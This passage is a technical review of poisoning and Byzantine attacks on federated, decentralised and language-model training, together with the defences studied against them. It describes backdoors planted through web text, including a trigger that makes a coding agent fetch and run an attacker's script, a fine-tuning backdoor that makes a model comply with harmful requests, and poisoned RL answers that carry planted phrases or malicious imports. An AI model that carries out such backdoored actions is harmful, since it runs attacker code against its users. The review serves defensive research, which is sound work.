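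Combining robustness with privacy is harder than achieving either alone, as the robustness coefficient κ shows. Suppose 90 clients are honest and 10 are Byzantine, and the noise in each honest update has total variance V. If the server could average only the honest updates, the squared error would be V/90. Even with the lowest possible κ, 0.125, a robust rule's guarantee allows an error of V/8, about 11 times as large.

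### The three-way trade-off

Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, compare the known guarantees. One of them, which Allouah and colleagues proved in 2023, bounds the final error by a sum of the order

d / ((n − f)ε²) + (f/n) / ε² + (f/n) · M²,

where M is a limit on the length of gradients. The first term is the cost of privacy, and the last is the cost of tolerating attackers. The middle term appears only when a system needs both. Halving ε quadruples the first two terms. Recruiting more clients shrinks the first, but not the others if the share of attackers stays the same.

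The middle term does not grow with the size of the model, but this requires an impractical aggregation rule. Touat and colleagues point out that the rule must consider every possible set of f clients to exclude. With 100 clients and ten attackers, there are about 17 trillion such sets.

The 2023 result also assumes that no gradient is longer than M and that the loss is strongly convex. The first assumption fails even for the simple loss x²/2, whose gradient, x, can be arbitrarily large. Islamov and colleagues removed both assumptions, so their theorem can apply to neural networks. It needs only a smooth loss and gradient noise in which extreme values are very rare.

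Their algorithm combines robust aggregation with two kinds of momentum. Each client keeps a running estimate of its momentum and clips each correction to that estimate before sending it. Suppose the momentum stays at 5, the estimate starts at 0 and the clipping limit is 1. Clipping the momentum itself would send 1 in every round, but with clipped corrections the estimate reaches 5 after five rounds. Clipping therefore no longer causes a permanent error, although each message still contains privacy noise.

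The new theorem covers more kinds of training but does not remove the trade-off. Its error bound still rises with the size of the model, the strength of the privacy guarantee and the share of attackers. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues tested the algorithm only on MNIST, and their definition of privacy covers individual training examples, not a client's whole dataset.

Adding noise after aggregation gives attackers less cover, because honest updates stay close together while the robust rule compares them. Giskard does this, and it protects each participant's whole dataset, but it needs a very large number of participants. By its privacy analysis, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of

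√(T · d · K / (2ρ)),

where T is the number of training rounds, K the number of search steps, and ρ here measures how much privacy the system gives up. Take 100 rounds, 10,000 parameters, ten search steps and ρ = 1, which corresponds to an ε of about 8 at δ = 0.00001. The standard deviation is then about 2,200. That is 0.2% of a million participants, but with only 1,000 participants the noise would be larger than the count itself.

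## Do the attackers studied resemble those a real system faces?

Many of the attackers studied do not resemble those a real system faces. Papers on attacks often give the attacker a fifth or more of the clients, which would be extremely expensive in a system that trains on millions of phones. Norm clipping seems to be enough against untargeted attacks when the attacker controls only as many phones as it plausibly could. This conclusion does not cover backdoors or small groups of institutions, nor does it apply to language models that learn from public web text, where a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor.

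### The price of a large share

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, considered what an attacker would need to control many clients of a system like Gboard, which has about a billion installations. To send false updates, the attacker has to break into each device. It could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock their software, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or hijack a popular app. It would then have to hide from antivirus software and Android's own security checks, and pay engineers to keep its code working as the real app changed. Buying enough phones to make up 25% of Gboard's installations would alone cost more than $6 billion.

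Anyone who controlled that many phones could also make money more directly, by stealing passwords, faking ad clicks or demanding ransoms. An insider at the app's developer might easily reach a large share of clients, but that person could probably control the server too, and nearly all the defences assume an honest server.

From surveys and discussions with experts, Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could plausibly compromise at most about 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and about 0.1% for data poisoning. The second limit is higher because tampering with the data on a phone does not require breaking into its software. For Gboard, these limits correspond to 100,000 and one million phones. Both are expert judgements rather than counts of compromised devices in a running system.

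Percentages can be misleading for smaller systems, because the attacker's cost depends on the number of devices. In an app with 100,000 users, 0.01% is ten phones, which would cost $250, and even 1% would cost only $25,000. These estimates also assume that the operator can stop one person from registering thousands of fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an operator who can't should solve that problem before using federated learning.

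### What small shares achieve

They then simulated training with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which the server sampled 25 to 50 per round. They used earlier attacks and two stronger ones of their own. In the new data-poisoning attack, each malicious client trains on many mislabelled examples, which makes its update long and harmful. In the new model-poisoning attack, the client trains the model to increase its loss, then scales the update to do as much damage as the server's rule allows.

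The table shows accuracy under plain averaging. Purchase is a set of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper is inconsistent about FEMNIST. These figures come from its introduction, but its results section reverses their order, reporting a loss of about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning.

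A more serious problem is that Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded each model's best accuracy in any round. Against averaging, their model-poisoning client multiplies its update by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰. They observe that one such update stops all further learning, and honest updates of normal length could not repair the damage. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients malicious, the server would sample a malicious client about once in 200 rounds. The best accuracy probably dates from before the first time it did. If so, the last column measures how much the model had learned by then and is little evidence of whether averaging can withstand the attack.

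In a large system, an unprotected average would fail sooner, probably within a few rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a production server may sample up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size, 39% of rounds would include at least one malicious client even if only 0.01% of all clients were malicious.

The results for robust rules are more convincing. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks at the plausible shares lowered accuracy by less than one point on all three datasets, and in most settings this was still true when 1% of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a model-poisoning attack by 0.1% of clients for 5,000 rounds, to see whether small errors would accumulate. Accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with clipping. At a share of 10%, the trimmed mean did worse than clipping on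 FEMNIST, although it has stronger theoretical support.

They also found that limiting how many examples each client may train on is a simple defence against data poisoning. The app can enforce this limit because a data-poisoning attacker does not control its software. In their tests, the average client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, while the strongest attacks used 20,000 and 50,000 per malicious client.

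They concluded that simple defences are enough against untargeted attacks on large production systems. Their experiments support this for clipping, since the attacker knew the clipping limit and still did little damage. The conclusion does not cover backdoors, which are targeted attacks. The word-prediction backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues also needed only 0.01% of clients, although this was under plain averaging. Wang and colleagues' edge-case backdoors survived clipping when attackers took part often enough.

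### What protection costs when nobody attacks

If attacks are rare, an operator has to weigh them against how much a defence lowers accuracy in every ordinary training run. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with no attacker and 1,000 clients whose data differed.

| Rule | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Average, norm clipping or trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
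| DnC | 86.1% |
| RFA (geometric median) | 84.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Certified voting among groups | 74.2% |
| CRFL | 64.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients reduced the accuracy of plain averaging by 1.5 points on this dataset. The median reduces accuracy by 2.4 points even without an attack, so an operator who expected nothing worse than this poisoning would lose accuracy by switching to it. Krum reduces accuracy by almost 40 points. Multi-Krum is nearly as accurate as averaging, but with 5,000 clients per round the server would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates. Norm clipping is the easiest of these defences to justify because it causes almost no loss of accuracy and adds almost no computation.

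These costs may explain why few software platforms offer the other rules. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) listed 14 platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. Only IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower offered a robust aggregation rule. The paper classed Flower and five others as simulators only, which leaves two platforms with a robust rule among the eight it considered suitable for real deployment.

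The list describes what the software provides, but operators may add their own defences or leave the built-in ones switched off. The list may also understate the protection available, because 12 of the 14 platforms support differential privacy, which usually involves clipping each client's update. Some platforms without a listed security feature may therefore already include clipping, the defence that worked best for its overhead.

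### How often a malicious client takes part

Chen and colleagues also argued that researchers overstate how often attackers can act. Many experiments place a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, whereas a real server samples clients at random. Chen and colleagues supported their argument with two calculations for a system that samples ten of 100 clients per round, but both make the attacker's task look harder than it usually is.

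The first calculation concerns an attack that needs at least four malicious clients in a round. By this calculation, 71 of the 100 clients would have to be malicious for a round to include at least four with 99% probability, which is close to the exact number, 69. But few attackers need four malicious clients in almost every round. An attack that plants a backdoor gradually can use whichever malicious clients the server picks.

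The second concerns an attack that lasts for five consecutive rounds. The probability of sampling one given client five times running is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, which they call almost impossible. This is correct for an attacker with a single client. An attacker with several needs only one of them to be sampled each time. With five malicious clients, the chance that at least one takes part in a round is

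1 − (90 · 89 · 88 · 87 · 86) / (100 · 99 · 98 · 97 · 96) ≈ 0.42,

and the chance of this in five consecutive rounds is 0.42⁵, or about 0.012. That is more than 1,000 times their figure. Training also gives the attacker many chances to get such a run. The last column of the table shows the probability that at least one occurs during 500 rounds, the length of training that Chen and colleagues used for text and tables of records.

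| Malicious clients out of 100 | At least one in a given round | In five given rounds running | In five consecutive rounds at some point in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.15% | 43% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2% | 98% |
| 10 | 67% | 13% | Almost 100% |

Random sampling therefore matters a great deal to a lone attacker and much less to one who controls 5% of the clients. Its effect also depends on the attack. An attack that splits its trigger into four pieces is less effective if the pieces rarely arrive together, while simple repeated poisoning depends mainly on the attacker's average share.

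They have a stronger objection to another common assumption, that the attacker sees every honest update before sending its own. *Hammer and Anvil* is among the papers that assume this. In a real system, such an attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might miss the server's deadline. Not every attack needs this information, however. Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum was almost as harmful when the attacker saw only the clients it controlled.

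### Backdoors under less tidy conditions

Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks to measure the effect of more realistic conditions. The attacks included model replacement, the distributed trigger, edge-case backdoors, Neurotoxin and A3FL. The tests used photographs, handwritten characters, news articles, film reviews, shopping records and hospital records, but only four of the attacks worked with text and records. Between 1% and 10% of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server sampled ten clients at random in each round.

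In the ideal setting, clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In the practical setting, their data differed, slower devices trained for less time, and some updates never arrived. Chen and colleagues averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of training and recorded how much it fluctuated, because the rate in the final round alone can be high by chance.

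In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time on many datasets, but results in the practical setting varied more. On the hospital records, the edge-case backdoor remained effective, but the distributed trigger, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse. On the shopping records, the distributed trigger worked well at one proportion of malicious clients, but clean accuracy also collapsed at that proportion, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR-10 and both kinds of text.

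Adding malicious clients did not always make a backdoor stronger. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that attacks are unreliable in practice, though chance variation between training runs could also explain it.

The two settings differ in data, devices and connections, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of these weakened the attacks. Chen and colleagues also barred attackers from scaling up their updates, arguing that scaling harms clean accuracy and exposes the attack. Scaling is the central step of model replacement, so that attack's poor performance without it is unsurprising.

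Chen and colleagues used no defence because they wanted to measure the risk to the plain averaging that most platforms use. They also implemented untargeted attacks but left out the results because they were incomplete, so their evidence for the general claim that researchers overstate the risk of poisoning comes only from backdoors. Even one attacker in 100 clients is 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for model poisoning on phones, so the attackers in the study are still strong by that standard.

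Flaws in evaluation can make defences look better or worse than they are. According to Chen and colleagues, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, a 2023 paper by Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, found that about 40% of earlier studies had clients send single gradients instead of using federated averaging. Federated averaging needs fewer rounds, which gives attackers fewer opportunities, so those studies probably overstated the danger. Khan and colleagues also found that a defence called FedRecover did well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10. Testing it only on the easier datasets would have understated the danger.

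### Reasons to prepare for a stronger attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues relied on simulations, as did Chen and colleagues, and neither group used records of attacks on live federated systems. Their results can indicate what an attacker with a given share could do, but not how often anyone attempts an attack.

A lack of reported attacks would be only weak evidence that none had happened, because an operator might not notice one. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would have reached 85% accuracy but instead reaches between 78% and 82%. The operator has never seen the better model and may assume that the data allow no higher accuracy. A competitor could profit from such a small, lasting loss. A backdoor is even harder to notice.

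The history of these defences is another reason to assume a worst-case attacker. Krum withstood the crude attacks of 2017 but failed against small, coordinated deviations two years later. A guarantee that covers arbitrary updates does not depend on predicting the next attack, although it still requires a limit on the number of malicious clients. It also covers accidents, whose scale is not limited by an attacker's resources. A faulty software release could corrupt the updates from every phone of a certain model, and these phones could easily exceed 0.1% of clients.

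A large share of malicious clients is most clearly plausible in small groups of institutions, because one rogue hospital in a group of four is 25% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups because banks and hospitals sign contracts, maintain their systems professionally and risk prosecution, and an intruder would have to control the training software for a long time without being discovered. They tested only data poisoning in this setting, with customers or patients submitting false records to 50 institutions. It had no effect even on plain averaging, because honest records far outnumbered the false ones. This result is reassuring about dishonest customers, but they did not test their argument about dishonest institutions, which rests on incentives.

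### Is data poisoning easier to withstand?

Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) proved that the smallest error a training method can guarantee is of the same order whether attackers can only corrupt data or can send arbitrary updates. This suggests that defences against arbitrary updates may not be excessive, even if most real attackers can only corrupt data.

The proof shows why the freedom to send any vector helps attackers so little. It relies on the same ambiguity as the seven-hospital example, in which the server cannot tell honest specialists from attackers. Attackers can create that ambiguity just by training exactly as instructed on a plausible false dataset.

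Farhadkhani and colleagues also considered poison spread thinly across everyone's data. Suppose the attacker corrupts all the data of f workers and b of the m examples that each other worker holds. The unavoidable error is then of the order

(f/n) · G²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ,

where G² measures how much honest workers disagree, σ² is the variance of the gradients within one worker's data, and μ again describes the steepness of the loss. If an attacker corrupts all the data of 10% of workers, the first term is 0.1 · G²/μ. If it instead corrupts 10% of every worker's examples, the second term is 0.1 · σ²/μ. Concentrating the poison is therefore more harmful when workers differ from one another more than the examples within each worker do. Thinly spread poison has a different advantage, since comparing workers cannot expose a fault that they all share. The method that reaches this limit adds a robust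 step inside each worker.

These results concern error on the training data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found a difference when they examined performance on new data. They measured stability, which is how much the model's loss on any input can change when one honest training example changes. A stable method performs about as well on new data as on the training data.

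If f of n workers have poisoned data, they add instability of order f/(n − f). If the f workers are instead Byzantine and make up at least a third of the total, the added instability can be at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)). With 40 bad workers out of 100, the two expressions are about 0.67 and 1.41, ignoring constants.

The difference arises because Byzantine workers can react to what they see during training. Take nine workers, three of them Byzantine, and a rule that averages the group of six updates with the smallest variance. Three honest workers send 1, three send −1, and the Byzantine workers send 2. The rule keeps the 1s and 2s and returns 1.5, although the honest average is 0. Suppose one honest training example then changes slightly, and the Byzantine workers notice and switch to sending a million. The rule discards their updates and returns a value close to 0. That one example therefore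 determines whether the model drifts steadily in one direction or stays where it is. An attacker who can only poison data cannot do this, because it has to choose the data before training starts.

Boudou and colleagues proved this gap for convex losses and one aggregation rule. When fewer than a third of workers are Byzantine, they have only an upper bound, so the true difference may be smaller. An attacker could plausibly control far less than a third of the phones in a system, but could control one hospital in a group of three. For a phone system, the number of clients an attacker can reach probably matters more than this gap, and Shejwalkar and colleagues thought a data-poisoning attacker could reach ten times as many.

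### Poisoning a language model through the web

Attackers have a much easier route against large language models. Developers first train these models to predict text from an enormous collection, most of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. An attacker needs no access to any machine and only has to publish text that the developer later collects. According to earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, an attacker might be able to alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

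Researchers used to describe such attacks by the share of training text that the attacker controls. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

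The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents make up 0.00016% of the training text. As models grow, a fixed number of poisoned documents therefore becomes a smaller share of the data, but the attack is no less likely to succeed.

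This fits the earlier account that backdoors persist because clean text almost never contains the trigger. Clean text can still weaken a backdoor. In a separate test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and this behaviour slowly faded as training continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and here too its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

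Producing gibberish does little harm, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to be an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

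One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of an AI company. A user at that company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not have to do anything after training. The table shows how often the backdoor worked at the end of training. The agent made 32 attempts at each prompt, and the attack counted as successful if at least one contained the malicious command.

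| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of several attempts succeeded. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce that figure. The true average per attempt is at least that high, and could be much higher if some prompts triggered the backdoor nearly every time and others never did. Even 8% would be serious, because an agent that works for many users makes many attempts. Without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

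The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as a programmer's note, which stated that the trigger called for the command. In the largest model, poison that imitated conversations with an agent achieved only 3.2% with the file path. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a learned pattern of response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. The technical documents are also harder to filter out because they have no distinctive format.

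This attack needed far more poison than the one that produced gibberish. A 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that was in a single training run, and 20 times as much poison worked slightly less often. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger at these lower levels. The finding that 250 documents are enough has therefore not yet been shown to hold for an agent that runs malicious commands after full training.

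Clean training can also remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that teach a model to refuse harmful requests gave a success rate above 90%. Further clean training, in which the model learned to prefer the better of two answers, then deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training, but the success rate of their file-path backdoor fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. The results probably differ because the clean examples in the first case concerned harmful requests, as the backdoor did, while those in the second had nothing to do with file paths.

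Attackers can also target the materials that developers share. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and saved models can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

Robust aggregation offers little protection against any of these routes. If many machines train on the same poisoned text, every honest worker's update reflects the poison, so none stands out. Hu and colleagues recommend controlling where training text comes from. Because some poison will still get through, they also recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, limiting its permissions and asking a person to approve risky actions.

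## What happens when strangers train a language model together?

Strangers have trained a language model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. It performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023. The checks in such projects mainly catch people who want payment without doing the work. They protect much less against someone who does useful work and hides a backdoor in it.

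Open training is closer to the original Byzantine setting than training on phone keyboards or across groups of hospitals. Nobody vets the workers, and one operator can register many identities without breaking into anyone else's device. Each worker can also have a lot of influence. In a run that combines 20 updates per round, one worker supplies 5% of the result, 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered plausible for model poisoning on phones.

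Some open projects also pay their workers, which attracts cheats who have no wish to harm the model. They may copy another worker's update, or register twice and send the same update from both accounts. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a related problem on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for AI work. In an earlier Bittensor project, participants trained separate models of up to 14 billion parameters, and only the winner earned a reward, which encouraged them to keep their models to themselves.

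### Repeating a stranger's work

The most direct check is to do the work again. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol that does this without a trusted server. The training data are public, and so is the random seed that selects each worker's mini-batch, so anyone can recompute what a worker should have sent. Unlike DRACO, which has several workers compute every gradient, the protocol repeats only a random few:

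1. Each worker computes its gradient and publishes a hash, a short fingerprint that stops it from changing the gradient later.
2. The workers cut their gradients into slices. Each worker collects one slice from everybody and combines the copies with centred clipping.
3. The workers jointly generate a random number that nobody can predict. It selects a few validators and a worker for each of them to check.
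4. Each validator recomputes that worker's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own, and accuses the worker if the fingerprints differ.
5. Everyone else then recomputes the disputed gradient. They ban the accused worker if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false.

A worker could also falsify the slice it combines. If the workers repeat centred clipping until the result stops changing, the clipped differences from that result add up to zero, so a reported result can be checked by adding them. In the seven-worker example with two values of −10 and a clipping limit of 0.2, the correct result is 0.95. If the worker combining the slice reported 0.5, the differences would add up to 0.6 instead of zero. For longer slices, each worker measures its clipped difference along a random direction and publishes only that number, so the check requires little communication.

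Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, seven of them Byzantine. With strong clipping and one validator per step, the model recovered from every attack except *A Little Is Enough*, which required two validators, or an eighth of the computing power. The honest workers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. The protocol also worked for ALBERT-large, a small language model, with the same share of attackers. The researchers left *A Little Is Enough* out of those tests because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication at every step.

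The checks limit how many false updates an attacker can send. If the protocol draws one validator and one target at random, the chance that an honest worker checks a particular attacker is at least 9/16 · 1/15, or 3.75% per step. An attacker therefore sends about 27 false updates on average before it is caught, whether it sends them in a row or spreads them over months. Clipping limits the harm from each one. But none of the attacks in the main tests was a backdoor, so it is unclear whether 27 clipped updates from each of several attackers could plant one.

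Gorbunov and colleagues proposed a rule for dealing with operators who use multiple identities. A newcomer must compute gradients correctly for many consecutive steps before its updates count. An operator with 100 identities then has to do the computation of 100 workers, so its influence depends on its hardware rather than its number of accounts. They call this rule a heuristic, and it doesn't stop an attacker who can afford the hardware.

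Exact recomputation can also make an honest worker fail the check. Different graphics processors (GPUs) can round the same calculation differently, and a fingerprint changes completely if one digit of the gradient changes.

### Paying for useful updates

Current open runs that share updates use looser checks than exact recomputation. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced Gauntlet, which scores each update by how much it helps the model. They wanted workers to be free to improve on the standard method, for example by processing more data, and exact recomputation would treat any such change as cheating.

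As in Zeno, the main score is based on how much an update reduces the loss when a validator tests it, in this case on random training data. These scores vary a lot between rounds, and the validator has time to test only a few workers per round. It therefore ranks the tested workers against one another and keeps a long-term rating for each worker, similar to a chess rating.

A copied update would get a good score, so the validator also assigns each worker its own portion of data. An honest worker's update should help more on that portion than on random data. A copier's update came from someone else's portion, so it is equally likely to do better or worse on the copier's own. The validator records +1 or −1 for each comparison and keeps a running average. A worker that passes 80% of the time averages 0.6, while a copier averages about zero. Multiplying the rating by this average brings a copier's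 rating close to zero.

Payment rises with the square of the difference between a participant's final score and the lowest score in the group. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, an operator with ten GPUs would earn 100 units under one identity but a total of only ten under ten identities. This discourages people from splitting their hardware across identities for profit, but a saboteur may not care about the payment.

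Combining the updates, usually the server's job, remains simple. In the 2025 run, the system took the 15 workers with the best scores, rescaled their updates to equal length and averaged them. It then used only the sign of each parameter's average, so every parameter moved by the same amount. No worker could dominate by sending a huge update. But an operator who controlled eight of the 15 workers would have a majority, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour may escape the scoring system.

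A backdoor is the clearest example, because the validator's data, like FLTrust's clean examples, are unlikely to contain the trigger. Testing whether a participant trained on its assigned data doesn't help, because an attacker can train on that data and add poisoned examples.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet for a much larger run. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and each worker was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Workers trained for 20 minutes between exchanges and compressed their updates more than 146-fold, so communication took 70 seconds per round. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%.

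The hardware requirement makes false identities expensive, but it also keeps the group small. The run combined a mean of 16.9 updates per round, so each selected worker supplied about 6% of the combined update. The system scaled updates relative to their median length, which stops a worker from gaining influence by sending a longer update but does not stop several workers from pushing the model in the same direction.

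Recomputing one worker's contribution per round would add only about 6% to the run's computation. But the compression leaves most of each update unsent, and the worker carries part of the remainder into later rounds. To recompute a contribution, a validator would therefore need a reliable record of what the worker carried over, as well as the worker's data.

Checks become harder when a model is too large for each worker to hold. Some projects give each worker a few of the model's layers, and the workers pass intermediate results to one another. *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that Byzantine guarantees for parameter gradients are not directly comparable with this setting, because a malicious worker can corrupt the intermediate results. In the paper's tests, duplicating every worker's computation detected all the attacks but halved the speed of training. Duplication can also show only that two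 workers disagree, so finding out which is right takes a third copy or a trusted machine. *SENTINEL* proposes a check that avoids the duplication.

### Sending answers instead of updates

Reinforcement learning lets strangers contribute without sending updates. The model attempts many problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Strangers can generate the answers, which takes much of the computation, and the answers are easy to send over ordinary connections because they are only text.

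In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics and coding problems. Anyone could volunteer to generate answers, but a trusted cluster computed the updates. The volunteers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster. They sent text rather than gradients, so the project could not use Krum or the other aggregation rules and had to check the text instead.

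Trusted validators ran several checks:

- Each volunteer sends a compact record of the model's internal activations as it processes the answer. The validator feeds the finished text through the model and compares. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator can process all the words at once.
- The validator examines how probable the model considered each word. Otherwise, a cheat could write the answer with a small model and run it through the large one only to produce the record.
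- An answer must end where the model might plausibly stop, since a cheat can save computation by cutting answers short.
- A formula based on the volunteer's address chooses the problems, so that nobody can pick easy ones.

The activation record tolerates small differences between GPUs, which avoids the problem with exact fingerprints. If a validator rejects a volunteer's file, the system penalises the volunteer and removes them from the run.

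Prime Intellect, the company behind that run, used a later version of the activation check in SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate training data. More than 1,250 GPUs joined within three days. The table compares SYNTHETIC-2 with the other open runs.

| Run | Parameters | What strangers contributed | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B (2025), the first Gauntlet run | 1.2 billion | Updates | 15 updates selected per round, 20,000 rounds |
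| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Answers | About 4.5 times the trusted cluster's computation |
| SYNTHETIC-2 | – | Training data | Over 1,250 GPUs |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Updates | At least 70 workers in total |

The table leaves out two other internet-based runs, INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion), because they accepted only approved participants.

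There is little evidence about how much cheating took place. Lidin and colleagues say in their account of Templar-1B that rescaling the updates reduced the impact of Byzantine workers, which suggests that there were some, but they do not count them. During the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 workers submitted updates in each round and the system used 16.9. The limit of 20 updates per round would alone have excluded at least 4.4 of the other 7.5, and the filter also removed honest work of low quality, so the number of excluded updates does not measure cheating. A low count of detected cheats would not prove that a run was safe either, because a successful backdoor would not be in the count.

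### How a correct answer can carry poison

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed that attackers can poison other people's models by sending answers that are correct. Their experiments used a common form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, GRPO collects a group of answers and gives each a reward r, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then calculates

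advantage = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes every word of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because every word shares the same advantage, an attacker can add an irrelevant sentence to a correct solution and the model learns both.

Suppose a group has 12 answers, and the attacker's three are the only correct ones. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each poisoned answer has an advantage of about 1.7. More generally, if a share p of the answers is poisoned and only those are correct, their combined push on the model is

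p · √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)).

This is largest, at 0.5, when half of the answers are poisoned, but it is still 0.4 when only a fifth are. As honest models improve, more of their answers earn the reward too, and the attacker's advantage shrinks.

The main experiments had four participants, one of them malicious, each training its own copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They exchanged answers to school mathematics problems or coding tasks for 100 rounds. Blagoev and colleagues tried four attacks:

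- The attacker began each solution with the phrase "All hail to the thief".
- It changed calculations so that 2 + 2, or 2 × 2, made 5.
- It wrote programs that imported a code library under its control.
- It generated 80 answers to each problem and sent the longest one that earned the highest reward, so that the models would learn to waste computation.

They also tested two defences. In the first, a likelihood check, each participant runs incoming answers through its own model and rejects any that contain a word outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. In the second, a separate 14-billion-parameter model checks each answer for errors or irrelevant content, and any answer found to have either loses its reward.

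| Attack | Effect on honest models, no defence | Likelihood check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted phrase | In almost 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Attacker's code library | In over 50% of programs | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Success rate of about 90% | Failed | Attack worked at first, then faded |
| Overlong answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

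The likelihood check missed the false sum because "5" is among the 50 likeliest continuations of "2 + 2 =". It missed the overlong answers because the model did write them. The check also requires all participants to have the same model, which is not the case in some decentralised systems.

The judge rejected about a quarter of good, honest solutions, and its accuracy depended heavily on the set-up. It accepted 86% of the answers with the planted phrase when Blagoev and colleagues asked for a verdict without reasoning, but about 4% when it explained its criticisms first. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 37% even with reasoning. A length limit could reduce the harm from overlong answers, but it would have to suit the task.

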